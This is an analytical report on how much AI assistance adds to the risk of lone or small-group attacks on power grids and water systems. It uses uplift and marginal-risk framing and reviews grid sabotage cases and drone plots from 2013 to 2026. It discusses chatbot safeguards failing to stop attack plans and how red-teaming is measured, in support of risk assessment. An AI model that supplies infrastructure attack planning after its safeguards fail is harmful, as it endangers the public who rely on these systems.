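# How much AI assistance lowers the bar for low-resource attacks on critical infrastructure

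## What the question asks and how it can be answered

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power and water, on which public safety and the economy depend. Individuals and small groups attacked these systems before chatbots existed, and some did real damage. Today the same people can ask an AI model for technical advice, have it write or run software, or use a drone that flies partly on its own. It is hard to measure how much AI adds to the threat, because that requires comparing today's world with the same world without AI, which no one can observe.

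### Power grids and water systems

In a power grid, power stations generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution lines deliver it to homes and businesses. Transmitting at high voltage reduces the electricity lost along the way, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Electricity Delivery and its Environmental Impacts*. Substations switch electricity between lines or change its voltage.

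North America has four such grids, with only a few small links between them. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), written by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the reliability of the US grid, describes each one as "essentially one large machine". Customers use electricity the instant generators produce it, so operators must constantly balance supply and demand.

Most faults on a grid do not spread. Circuit breakers cut off the affected section, such as a line that a storm has brought down, as the US Department of Energy explains in *Electricity grid*. Operators of transmission networks also follow the N-1 rule: the grid should be able to lose any single line, cable, transformer or generator without cutting anyone's supply. This is a rule of thumb, not a guarantee, and Gjerde and Kjølle (2017) point out in *Electricity supply security* that it takes no account of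 how likely each loss is. Still, it means that damage to one piece of the transmission network often causes no outage, while damage to the distribution network tends to cut power to a neighbourhood or a town.

The links that let one area draw power from another can also spread failures. On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio without any attack spread through eastern Canada and then into New York and New England. Most local failures do little damage and a very few do an enormous amount, which makes any estimate of average damage unreliable.

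A water utility takes water from a river, reservoir or well, treats it, and pumps it to customers. Sensors report tank levels, pressure and water quality, controllers run the pumps, valves and chemical dosing, and staff monitor it all on screen. These systems are the utility's operational technology, as distinct from the office network that handles email and bills. News reports often blur the two. A "hack of a water utility" in a headline may mean that an intruder got into the controls, or only that one stole customer data from the billing system.

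Most water systems serve a single area, so a failure in one town has no continent-wide network to spread through. Stored water and manual operation often give staff time to respond, but utilities may differ in how well they cope. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of US officials, researchers and representatives of five sectors, including water and energy. It found large differences in money, staff and expertise between providers, both within and across sectors. A single figure for the chance of a successful attack on a water utility therefore averages over very different organisations.

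### Who counts as a low-resource attacker

A low-resource attacker is a lone person or small group without state backing, much money or specialist training. How far that is from a criminal group or a state is easiest to see on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce:

| Level | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
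|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Individual professional | One capable specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate | About ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state-backed group | About 100, in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| Top priority of a leading state | About 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

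The low-resource attacker belongs in the top row. An attacker in the second row may also work alone and have almost as little money, but is trained. RAND puts insiders, such as a disgruntled employee, on the same level as crime syndicates because their access to the organisation makes up for their lack of money. That seems right for infrastructure too, so an attacker who acts alone is not necessarily low-resource.

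RAND built the scale for operations against computer systems and the secrets on them, so it fits physical attacks only loosely. Its budgets still apply, but its skill levels do not, because someone who ranks as an amateur at hacking might have ten years of experience as an electrician.

AI might raise low-resource attackers to a higher level of capability. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks but left out amateur attacks on critical infrastructure because they judged hobby hackers generally unable to carry them out. That may be true of hackers without AI, but it can't settle whether AI changes what they can do. The most developed calculation in the field therefore doesn't cover low-resource attacks on critical infrastructure.

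### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Uplift is how much AI improves an attacker's results compared with the other means available to that attacker. The baseline is the level of attacks and damage expected without AI. Marginal risk is expected harm with AI available minus expected harm without it.

Uplift is how much a model improves an attacker's chance of success, but the marginal risk to potential victims also depends on how many people attempt attacks. A model could triple a hobbyist's chance of getting into a control system and add no risk if no hobbyist wanted to try. A small improvement could add a lot of risk if thousands of people were willing to use it.

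The idea of marginal risk entered the AI debate largely through an argument over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that critics of such models should show how much danger the models add beyond that from closed models and existing technology such as web search. They reviewed seven commonly cited kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, and found that in most cases earlier studies had not clearly shown this.

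"Uplift" has a less settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents how organisations use it differently. The UK's AI safety institute applied it to help for bad actors, and researchers at RAND to any gain in human performance from AI. OpenAI, which rarely used the word, applied it to differences between versions of a model. Two reports of "uplift" may therefore describe entirely different things.

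A short formula ties the terms together:

**Expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average damage when it does**

Murray and colleagues use a slightly longer version, in which the number of attempts is the number of attackers times the attempts each makes per year. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) sets out the same breakdown for AI risks in general. Marginal risk is the formula's result with AI minus its result without AI.

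Suppose, for illustration, that attackers make 20 attempts a year, one in ten succeeds, and a success does $1 million of damage on average. Expected harm is $2 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 25 and the chance of success to 12 per cent, expected harm becomes $3 million, so the marginal risk is $1 million a year. If AI instead only emboldens five more people to try, and all of them fail, attempts still rise to 25 but there are still two successes. The chance of success drops to 8 per cent, expected harm stays at $2 million, and the marginal risk is zero, even though the police would have more plots to investigate and newspapers more to report.

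AI can raise or lower each factor. It might draw in people who would otherwise have given up, or help a determined attacker avoid mistakes. But it can also mislead people, as it did in a laboratory experiment in biology. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that volunteers with AI help received false details about the equipment in front of them, which caused "substantial confusion". Defenders have the same tools. A utility that uses AI to find and repair a software flaw before an attacker finds it lowers the attacker's chance of success, and faster repairs after an attack would lower the damage.

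Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is an open question. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in cyberattacks, but it could not establish whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of those attacks. A rise in recorded attacks might be due to AI or to better detection.

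The baseline also has problems. Murray and colleagues drew theirs mostly from records of the previous two or three years, arguing that few attackers were using AI much at the time. That approach was reasonable in 2025 but becomes less so every year. Data from before attackers used AI much are getting older, and the defences, the attackers' motives and the grid keep changing for reasons other than AI.

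### Why a plan proves little by itself

If a chatbot's safeguards (the measures its provider uses to try to stop it from helping with harm) fail, it may produce a plan for an attack when asked. The plan is evidence about the safeguards, but it is not by itself evidence of uplift. It may be wrong or beyond the user's means. It may also contain only what the user could have learned in an evening from a search engine, a manual or a knowledgeable acquaintance.

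*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a proper comparison as having three conditions. One group of people does a task with ordinary tools, including web search, but without AI. Another group does it with AI. The AI also does the task alone, which shows whether the people contributed anything or only passed on its answer. The uplift ratio is the score of people with AI divided by the score of people without it, so 1 means the AI didn't help and 5 means people performed five times as well with it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that reports of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, rarely include the group without AI. These exercises also usually end when the model produces harmful text, so they don't test what a user could do with it.

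The ratio can look alarming even when an attack is very unlikely to succeed. If AI raises the chance of success from one in a thousand to five in a thousand, the ratio is 5, but the attacker still fails 199 times out of 200. If everyone without AI fails, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating that as a warning that the model has turned an incapable person into a capable one. With a small group, the warning could easily be false, because even if all twenty people fail without AI, a twenty-first might succeed.

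Research on biological risks has more of these comparisons than research on infrastructure, and their results vary widely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table of such studies. In one laboratory trial, researchers found no evidence of uplift, but its eight participants were too few to rule out much. Another trial gave a ratio of 2.53 for one model and 1.70 for another, and in a study of 57 novices working at computers, accuracy rose about fourfold. The models, tasks and measures all differed, so these results can't be combined into a single figure. People in the group without AI may also use it anyway, and this problem will grow. Even a clean comparison with "just a search engine" is hard now that search engines show AI-generated answers.

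Plans could still be harmful, because saving someone a week of reading may lead them to attempt an attack they would otherwise only have imagined. A study that scores only the quality of the finished plan would miss this effect.

### Three kinds of help

"AI-assisted attack" can mean planning advice, help with hacking, or autonomy in a drone. Each needs its own comparison.

When a model gives planning advice, it explains, suggests and organises, and a person does everything else. Its help is compared with what that person could get from search engines, manuals and other people. Crichton and colleagues thought AI tools lower the barrier to entry for planning both physical attacks and hacking, because they condense large amounts of information cheaply. They added that AI alone is not necessarily a new threat, since capable and motivated attackers were already targeting infrastructure.

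Help with hacking can replace some of the attacker's labour as well as some of the reading, because a model can write a program, run it and correct its own errors. The fair comparison for this kind of help is with ready-made hacking tools and hired specialists. Software is also easy to run repeatedly, so this help could increase the number of attempts per attacker even if it doesn't make any one attempt more likely to succeed.

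An autonomous drone flies some or all of its route without a person steering it. Its software may be unrelated to any chatbot, and a chatbot's safeguards don't constrain it. The baseline for measuring how much autonomy helps an attacker is the same drone under manual control, or an attacker who arrives on foot. Many drone incidents involve no meaningful AI, so counting them all as AI attacks would inflate the total.

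### What the evidence can supply

Evidence on these questions comes from incidents, tests and mathematical models. The record of an incident shows that something happened, what damage it did and how the courts responded. It can't show what the same person would have done without AI, although chat records and computer logs may allow a reasonable guess. Incidents are also a skewed sample, because the public hears about successful attacks and plots that police broke up, but seldom about those that people quietly dropped. A test can supply the missing comparison if it includes a group without AI, but nobody can ethically run one on a live substation, so it measures performance on a stand-in for the real task. A model can cover events that have never occurred, but its results are only as reliable as its assumptions.

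| Case | Kind of evidence | What it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attacks on grids without known AI use | Incidents | A baseline for attempts, success and damage |
| Drone incidents and plots | Incidents | A baseline for drones, and any sign that autonomy mattered |
| The US Government Accountability Office's test of four chatbots | Test | What chatbots produce on request |
| Plots in which the attacker used a chatbot | Incidents | What people asked for and what came of it |
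| The AI-assisted intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico | Incident | How much of a real intrusion the AI carried out |
| The 2026 hacks of US water systems | Incidents | How often intrusions reach the controls, and with what effect |
| Studies of damage from a grid attack | Models | A range for the damage factor |
| Uplift trials and risk calculations | Tests and models | Estimates of how far AI shifts each factor |

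## Physical attacks on power grids without known use of AI, 2013 to 2026

Individuals and small groups have cut power to tens of thousands of people at a time without known help from AI. These attacks are the baseline for judging what AI adds, and they give a rough idea of each factor in the formula for expected harm.

### Metcalf and Moore County

In April 2013 one or more people attacked Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf transmission substation near San Jose, California. They did about $15 million of damage, and repairs took almost a month. Nobody died, and there was no large blackout because grid operators rerouted power. The FBI has announced no arrests, and the motive is unknown. Jon Wellinghoff, who chaired the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) at the time, called the attack terrorism, but the FBI said it had found no evidence of that. In 2015 an official at the Department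 of Homeland Security suggested that the attacker may have been an insider. If so, Metcalf doesn't belong in a count of low-resource attacks.

The attack in Moore County, North Carolina, did far more harm to the public. On 3 December 2022, someone disabled two Duke Energy substations, cutting power to more than 45,000 homes and businesses, according to the North Carolina Department of Public Safety (2022). Some waited as long as five days for power to return (George, 2025, *Moore County substation shooting attack still unsolved 3 years later*). Karin Zoanelli, an 87-year-old with chronic lung disease, died after the outage stopped her oxygen machine, and the medical examiner ruled her death a homicide (WSOC-TV, 2026, *Moore County family seeks justice four years after fatal substation attack*).

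Four years later, investigators have made no arrests. The county sheriff told WHQR (2023) that by the first anniversary they had followed hundreds of leads and interviewed hundreds of people. Warrants unsealed in December 2024 showed more tips that had not solved the case, according to ABC11's *Targeted attack on Duke Energy power grids in Moore County remains unsolved*. A reward of up to $100,000 is still available. Early theories included domestic extremism and hostility to a drag show in the county that day, but nobody has established a motive or the number of people involved.

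It is also unclear how much the attackers knew. The sheriff said they "knew exactly what they were doing". A retired FBI agent whom George interviewed inferred from the evidence they left behind that they were probably young and not professionals. Both could be right, because someone can know enough to cause an outage and still be careless in other ways.

### Burglars in Washington and Oregon

On Christmas Day 2022, Matthew Greenwood and Jeremy Crahan cut power to thousands of people in Washington State by damaging four substations in Pierce County, hoping to break into businesses and cash machines in the dark. According to prosecutors in the U.S. Department of Justice's *First of two defendants sentenced to prison for Christmas Day 2022 attack*, the men got only a small amount of money from a restaurant's cash register. The FBI arrested them on 31 December, before they could carry out plans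 for more outages.

The official damage figure was $3 million when prosecutors brought charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two charged with attacks on four Pierce County power substations*. KUOW's *Pierce County power-grid attacker sentenced to federal prison* reports that the figure had fallen to just over $235,000 by Crahan's sentencing, and that the court ordered the pair to repay $235,699. The number of customers affected is also uncertain. Prosecutors counted 8,000 at one site and more than 7,500 at two others, and gave no figure for the fourth, while The Columbian reported more than 30,000 in all. A baseline built from first reports of an attack could therefore be wrong by a factor of two for customers and more than ten for cost.

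Crahan, who had mainly kept watch, received 18 months in prison. Greenwood received three years of probation, including a year of home confinement.

Zachary Rosenthal had the same idea earlier that year. Between August and December 2022, he and others damaged seven power stations in Washington and Oregon and caused at least five outages, according to OPB's *Washington man pleads guilty to string of power station attacks* (2026). The attacks did about $911,000 of damage and interrupted power for about 8,592 people. KIRO 7's *Former Tacoma resident pleads guilty in string of power substation attacks* (2026) reports eight substations. The eighth is probably the one that Rosenthal's co-defendant, Nathaniel Cheney, admitted damaging, since OPB counts it separately from Rosenthal's seven. On 3 December 2026, Rosenthal pleaded guilty to damaging an energy facility, conspiring to damage others and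 stealing guns from a dealer.

Cheney pleaded guilty in October 2025 and faced up to five years in prison for an attack that did $26,000 of damage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Pleads Guilty to Damaging Energy Facility*. Rosenthal, who is already in prison for vehicular assault, is due to be sentenced on 1 April 2027.

Neither man's plea agreement connects him with extremists, and KUOW's *Tacoma man charged with sabotaging power grid 6 times* had already reported that no such link had turned up. At the time of the attacks, federal officials feared that neo-Nazis were behind them, and an FBI memo warned of people who hoped that attacks on the grid would cause society to collapse and start a race war. Other attacks in the region remain unexplained, including one in June 2022 that cut power to 7,500 customers.

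AI might affect people who cut power to commit burglaries differently from people who want to bring down a society. Burglars want a short local outage, and honest advice from a chatbot about the likely takings and sentence might deter them.

### Berlin

In Germany, political extremists have caused longer outages. On 9 September 2025, arsonists cut power to about 50,000 households and businesses in south-east Berlin. Reconnecting everyone took about 60 hours. Mandurino (2026), in *Tatverdächtige identifiziert*, reports that the damage was estimated at up to €70 million and that investigators suspect four people from the far left, aged 28 to 36. Police searched 17 homes and other premises in March 2026 and seized phones and other equipment, but taz reported at the time that there were no arrest warrants. The four were still under investigation a year after the attack, according to the news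 agency dpa-AFX's report *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026).

On 3 January 2026, in freezing weather, a second arson attack cut power to south-west Berlin. The outage affected about 45,000 households, or some 100,000 people, as well as more than 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. It was the city's longest outage since 1945. Three days later, about 24,700 households still had no power, DW (2026) reported, and the last were reconnected on 7 January.

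A far-left group called Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group) claimed responsibility for the attack, and the authorities confirmed that its statement was genuine. The group said its target was the fossil fuel industry and apologised to the area's less affluent residents (DW, 2026). Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation, and the government offered €1 million for information (Guilbert, 2026, *Germany offers €1 million reward for information on Berlin power grid attack*). By July investigators had reportedly identified suspects but gave no details.

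The Volcano Group had previously claimed an attack in March 2024 that stopped production at Tesla's factory outside Berlin for several days. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether the same people were responsible each time. If they were, they could have learned from experience much of what a newcomer might ask a chatbot.

Attacks in Germany continued through 2026. Rhein-Zeitung's *Massive Ausfälle* (2026) reports that an attack on a substation in June caused a large outage in the city of Reutlingen. ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026) reports that police arrested a 48-year-old man in September over a series of attacks on the power network in several states. Security officials in two states had at first said they could not rule out a foreign power. The man had claimed responsibility, and federal prosecutors took over the case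 because it was so serious, according to Abendzeitung's *Über 160 Sabotageziele?* (2026). If he acted alone, one person carried out attacks that officials had not ruled out as the work of a foreign power.

| Attack | People involved | Motive | Loss of power | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, April 2013 | Unknown | Unknown | No large outage | No arrests announced |
| Washington and Oregon, August to December 2022 | Rosenthal, Cheney and possibly others | Burglary | About 8,592 people, in at least five outages | Two guilty pleas |
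| Moore County, December 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | Over 45,000 homes and businesses, for up to five days | No arrests |
| Pierce County, Christmas Day 2022 | Two | Burglary | Over 15,500 customers by prosecutors' count, over 30,000 by a newspaper's | 18 months in prison; three years' probation |
| Berlin, September 2025 | Four suspects | Far-left, according to investigators | About 50,000 households and businesses, for up to 60 hours | Under investigation |
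| Berlin, January 2026 | Unknown | Opposition to fossil fuels, according to the group | About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses, for up to four days | Federal terrorism investigation |

Repair costs are a poor measure of harm. The Metcalf attack cost more than 60 times as much to repair as the Christmas Day attacks but caused no large outage. The number of customers who lost power is a better measure, but a customer may be a single flat or a care home, and an hour without power in summer is much less dangerous than four days in January.

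### The Baltimore plot

Brandon Russell, founder of the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division, and Sarah Beth Clendaniel received the heaviest sentences, though they never cut anyone's power. The FBI arrested them in February 2023. They had planned to attack several substations around Baltimore, hoping to cause chaos in a city with a large Black population. An FBI informant had been in contact with both. The Seven Lakes Insider's *FBI Increases Reward for Power Grid Attacks* (2023), a local report on the Moore County case, appears to refer to them when it mentions arrests over a similar plot, but nobody has shown a connection between the two cases.

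Clendaniel pleaded guilty and received 18 years in prison in September 2024. A jury convicted Russell in February 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years that August. Prosecutors said the plan could have caused more than $75 million of damage.

That figure is the damage the plotters hoped to cause, so it doesn't belong in a baseline of actual damage. But the plot counts as an attempt, and it shows that some people want to cause much more damage than the burglars did. Other people planned to use drones against the grid and also failed.

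### Whether AI played any part

Chatbots could have played little role in the American cases, given their dates. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Metcalf attack came nine years earlier, and Rosenthal's attacks began almost four months before the release. The Moore County attack came three days after it, and the Christmas Day attacks less than four weeks after. Neither the Justice Department's summary of the Christmas Day plea agreement nor OPB's account of Rosenthal's mentions AI.

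The German attacks are harder to judge, because by then anyone with a phone could use a chatbot. There has been no trial, so there is no public evidence to check. The devices that police seized in March 2026 might show what the four suspects looked up, but the suspects have challenged the seizure in court. If they win, investigators would have to return the devices and might not be able to use them as evidence, Mandurino reports. The Berlin attacks are therefore only provisionally part of the baseline.

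### How often people attack the grid

Famous cases can't show how common attacks are. For that there are two American counts, and they differ enormously.

The Department of Energy requires utilities to report serious disturbances, including physical attacks, vandalism, threats and suspicious activity. It received fewer than 100 reports of these four kinds for 2021 and more than 160 for 2022. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), through which the industry exchanges warnings, also takes voluntary reports of lesser incidents. It counted about 2,800 physical incidents in 2023, of which about 3 per cent (roughly 84, or between one and two a week) led to outages or other operational problems.

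The success rate for attackers who want to cause an outage is probably well above 3 per cent and below what convictions suggest, which is a wide range. The 3 per cent figure is too low because many of the people in the E-ISAC count were metal thieves, vandals or trespassers who had no wish to cut anyone's power. People who did set out to cause an outage often managed it. Rosenthal and the people with him caused at least five outages in seven attacks, and Greenwood and Crahan caused one at each of the four sites they damaged. But these cases ended in convictions, and an attempt that fails at the fence may never reach a court.

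The counts have other weaknesses. Utilities often don't know the culprit's motive, and they may report more incidents after a famous attack because their staff are more alert. The total also counts a cut fence and the loss of power to a whole county as one incident each.

Reports to the Department of Energy grew by more than 60 per cent from 2021 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed. Increases of that size can therefore happen without AI. Many people would blame AI for a similar rise in 2027, but the rise alone would not show that AI caused it. The cause of Germany's run of attacks in 2025 and 2026 is also hard to identify, because the attacks came after chatbots had spread and after the Volcano Group and others had shown how much attention such an attack attracts.

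### The security standard that followed Metcalf

The baseline includes the defences that governments and utilities have added to the grid since 2013. In March 2014 FERC ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the industry and runs E-ISAC, to draft a physical security standard. FERC approved the standard, CIP-014, that November.

The standard requires owners of transmission networks to identify each substation whose loss could make the grid unstable or set off failures that spread. Someone independent must check that assessment. The owner must then study the threats to each site, write a security plan and have an outside reviewer examine it. The standard is meant to prevent wide blackouts, not every local outage.

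Twelve days after the Moore County attack, FERC asked NERC to review whether the standard covered enough sites and required enough protection. NERC replied in April 2023 that the criteria for deciding which sites to assess were sound and did not need widening. But it found that some owners carried out the risk assessment inconsistently, and proposed clearer rules for that step. The two bodies held a public conference on the subject in August 2023.

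Some people thought this response was too timid, because a county had just gone without power for days. The argument for NERC's response is that protecting every substation equally would cost customers a great deal, and that the money might do more good spent on spare equipment and faster repairs. The standard's effectiveness is hard to judge, because no physical attack caused the kind of spreading blackout it guards against before 2014 or since.

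### What the attacks suggest about knowledge

Greenwood, Crahan and Rosenthal caused outages without a chatbot, and nothing in the accounts of their cases suggests they had specialist training. Lack of knowledge therefore did not always prevent people from causing a local outage, which limits how much AI could have helped these attackers. Rosenthal's group caused at least five outages in seven attacks, so perfect advice could have added at most two more, a 40 per cent increase, though it could also have led them to attack more often or do more damage each time.

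The attackers in these cases caused outages but achieved little else. The Christmas Day burglars took less from the cash register than they had to repay, and one of them went to prison. Rosenthal's outages affected fewer than 9,000 people. The Volcano Group's attack in January 2026 did far more harm, but the city had power again within four days. More people seem to know how to cause an outage than want to cause one, and the grid's spare capacity and repair crews limit the consequences. If this is right, AI advice adds most to the threat when it leads people to want to attack, or when it helps them do damage that repair crews can't quickly undo.

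This argument has a serious gap because it relies only on people who went ahead, and they already knew enough or didn't care whether they did. Their attacks prove that some people could manage without AI, but they don't show how many others a lack of knowledge has held back. If there are many such people, a good AI adviser could raise the number of attempts, even though it would have helped Rosenthal little.

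The Metcalf and Moore County attacks also fit the argument less well than the burglaries do. An insider may have carried out the Metcalf attack, and the sheriff thought that whoever carried out the Moore County attack knew what they were doing. Both attacks did more damage than the burglaries, which is consistent with knowledge mattering more as an attacker's aims grow, but neither case has been solved, so this is conjecture.

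### The worst case

The most important objection to using this record as a baseline is that it contains no disaster. No low-resource attacker is known to have blacked out a whole region of the United States between 2013 and 2026, but 14 years is a short time in which to look for a rare event. If the chance of such an attack succeeding were 19 per cent a year, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in 14 years. The record is therefore evidence against a yearly chance much above that, but it is too short to show whether the chance is one in ten, one in a thousand or zero.

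The difference matters because one very large blackout could do more harm than all the small ones combined. Suppose, for illustration, that a regional blackout would cost $5 billion and that the chance of an attacker causing one is 1 per cent a year. The expected harm is then $50 million a year, about 55 times what Rosenthal's attacks cost. If AI doubled that chance, the expected harm would rise by $50 million a year, but the record of incidents would probably look the same for decades.

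The worst case may still be unlikely, and a small group may be unable to cause it with or without AI. Wellinghoff treated the Metcalf attack as a warning of what a larger attack might do, while the grid's operators could point out that it caused about $15 million of damage but no large outage. Incident reports won't settle this quickly, so estimates of the worst case have to come from studies that simulate wide blackouts. The record is much more informative about local outages, for which the baseline was already substantial before chatbots could help attackers.

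## Drone incidents and plots, 2020 to 2026

The publicly known attempts to use drones against the American grid are mainly one crash and one FBI sting, and nobody lost power in either. A third and larger case, an alleged plot against an event at the White House in June 2026, did not involve infrastructure, but it shows what prosecutors believe a small group was trying to do with drones.

### The drone near a Pennsylvania substation

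In July 2020 a drone crashed on a rooftop near a substation in Pennsylvania without damaging equipment or interrupting the power supply. In an October 2021 bulletin to police, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Counterterrorism Center said they believed someone had modified the drone and had probably meant to damage or disrupt the substation, according to CNN's *Drone at Pennsylvania electric substation was first to 'specifically target energy infrastructure'* (2021). The agencies had reviewed drone incidents back to 2017 and knew of no earlier case like it in the United States.

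The agencies said only "probably." They had the wrecked drone and the crash site, but no suspect to question. Investigators still did not know who had flown it when ABC11 reported the story in November 2021, and the authorities do not appear to have charged anyone since. There is no informant, undercover agent, autonomy or AI in the public accounts of the incident, which happened more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

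The agencies sent the bulletin to make police more aware of drones, so any rise in reports after 2021 may be partly because officers were more alert, as with reports of attacks on foot.

### The Nashville plot

Skyler Philippi, from Columbia, Tennessee, got much closer to launching an attack, but with a great deal of help from the FBI. In June 2024 he told a paid FBI informant that he wanted to carry out a mass shooting, according to the affidavit filed with the Justice Department's *Motion to Seal Criminal Complaint* (2024). The informant introduced him to a second informant who lived nearer, and in August the second informant introduced him to an undercover FBI employee. Two more undercover employees joined in September, one of them posing as a supplier of explosives.

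By then Philippi was talking about the power grid. He said he had once been affiliated with Atomwaffen Division, whose founder went to prison over the Baltimore plot. He hoped widespread blackouts would speed up the collapse of society. In September he told the undercover employees that he wanted to fly a drone carrying explosives into a substation in Nashville.

He chose the target and drew up the plan himself. The undercover employees drove him to see the site and gave him drone parts he had asked for. When the drone he built gave him trouble, they found him another. They also supplied inert explosive devices. On 2 November he took the replacement drone on a test flight to learn how to operate it. Later that day the undercover employees told him that backing out would not change their relationship, and he answered that he was "fully committed". Agents arrested him at the launch site that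 night, with the drone switched on but nothing yet attached to it.

In September 2025 Philippi pleaded guilty to two federal charges, one for trying to destroy the substation and one for trying to use a weapon of mass destruction. He faces up to life in prison. The Justice Department's *Columbia Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Use a Weapon* gives his sentencing date as 8 January 2026, but there seems to be no report of a sentence.

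Philippi's case belongs in the count of attempts, but it can't be used to estimate an attacker's chance of success, because everyone who helped him worked for the FBI. They provided the working drone, the supposed explosives, the transport and the lookouts, and nobody knows whether he would otherwise have found real accomplices or given up. ABC News' *Man arrested after federal officials say he sought to destroy Nashville power* quotes Merrick Garland, the attorney general at the time, as saying that the FBI "had already compromised his plot". Philippi did have the intention, and he claimed to have spent about five months scouting power stations in another city before he met the undercover employees. If that's true, the FBI did not give him the idea.

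At the time of Philippi's plea, an FBI official said his attack could have cut power to thousands of homes and to hospitals. The 2022 attack on the Moore County substations cut power to more than 45,000 homes and businesses, and there is no sign that the attackers used a drone. Even by the official's account, other attackers had already caused a larger outage than the one Philippi was attempting, and by simpler means.

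The affidavit does not mention a chatbot either. Philippi learned from ordinary websites and from Terrorgram, a loose network of extremist channels on the messaging service Telegram. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, notes that Terrorgram published a magazine in 2022 with nearly 50 pages promoting attacks on infrastructure. A fair estimate of how much a chatbot could have helped Philippi would compare its help with that material rather than with having no information.

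### The alleged plot against a White House event

On 14 June 2026 the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), a mixed martial arts company, held a show on the South Lawn of the White House. Prosecutors allege, but have not proved, that a group of men who talked in online chats planned to fly drones carrying explosives into the event and then shoot people as they fled. The alleged targets included the president and other officials.

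The FBI said it had learned of a possible threat on 10 June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Agents arrested five men over the weekend of the event, two more about a week later, and an eighth in July. On 9 July a grand jury in Columbus, Ohio, indicted all eight for conspiring to provide material support to terrorists, which carries up to 15 years in prison, and for conspiring to commit murder, which carries up to life. The men are 19 to 32 years old and come from six states, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot* (2026).

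Two of them, Tycen Proper and Chandler Scaggs, pleaded not guilty on 16 July. According to the Associated Press' *2 charged in plot to attack the White House UFC event* (2026), the judge set their trial for 14 September, and the other six were still waiting to be moved to Ohio or to enter pleas there. No verdict appears to have been reported, and all eight are presumed innocent.

Accounts differ on how dangerous the group was. The U.S. attorney in charge of the case thought it "pretty likely" that one or more people were driving to Washington "to do something". Scaggs's lawyer pointed to his client's "naivety, lack of sophistication, and judgment". After reading the first criminal complaints, DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reported that the group had guns and marked-up maps, but that the documents described no confirmed explosive drones. The group also had far fewer people than the alleged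 plan called for. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that one phone held a chat with about 19 people, but many of them may have done no more than talk.

One defendant, William Falkner, is accused of conspiring to obtain and fly the drones, according to the Justice Department's *Belfair, Washington, man arrested by FBI in connection to planned attack* (2026). If the group never had a working armed drone, "drone plot" describes its members' alleged aim better than their abilities. They allegedly had guns, and might have killed people with those alone.

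Prosecutors' announcement of the indictment does not mention an informant or undercover agent, unlike in the Nashville case. The FBI learned of the two Californian defendants through the 19-year-old from Ohio, according to the complaint described in FOX 11 Los Angeles' *2 California men charged in thwarted drone and sniper plot* (2026). The case is therefore better evidence than Nashville of how far a group gets on its own, though a trial could still reveal a bigger role for the FBI. The announcement does not mention autonomous flight or AI. AI does come up in the group's alleged grievances, which included data centres' water use.

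| Case | What happened to the drone | Part played by informants or agents | Autonomy or AI | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, July 2020 | Crashed, no damage | None reported | None reported | No known charges |
| Nashville, November 2024 | Never launched in the attack | Two paid informants; undercover staff supplied the drone and inert explosives | None reported; he planned to fly it himself | Guilty plea; no sentence reported |
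| White House, June 2026 (alleged) | No explosive drone confirmed | None mentioned in the announcement of the indictment | None mentioned | Eight men indicted; two known not-guilty pleas; no verdict reported |

There were only two known drone attempts against the grid in more than six years, whereas the industry counted about 2,800 physical incidents in 2023 alone. There may be others that nobody noticed or made public. Two attempts are also far too few to estimate the chance of success. Even if drone attacks worked three times out of four, two in a row would fail one time in sixteen, and the Nashville attack could not have worked because the FBI controlled it.

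### Steered, preset and self-guiding drones

A person flying a drone by hand steers it for the whole flight and can change course at any moment. Software usually helps, for example by keeping the drone level.

On a preset route, software flies the drone between points that someone chose before take-off. Farmers and surveyors routinely use drones this way. The drone doesn't need to recognise anything on the ground, so this kind of autonomy needs little or nothing that most people would now call AI.

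A self-guiding drone makes some decisions in flight, using its sensors to interpret its surroundings and adjust its course, for example to keep a moving car in view. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Donohue (2025) described drones with tracking technology that can follow particular people or vehicles. This kind of image recognition is AI, but a drone that can follow a car may not be able to do anything else unaided.

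Many drones can be flown by hand, follow a preset route and avoid obstacles by themselves, and a pilot might use all three in one flight. Describing a drone as "autonomous" is therefore uninformative unless it is clear which part of the flight the software controlled.

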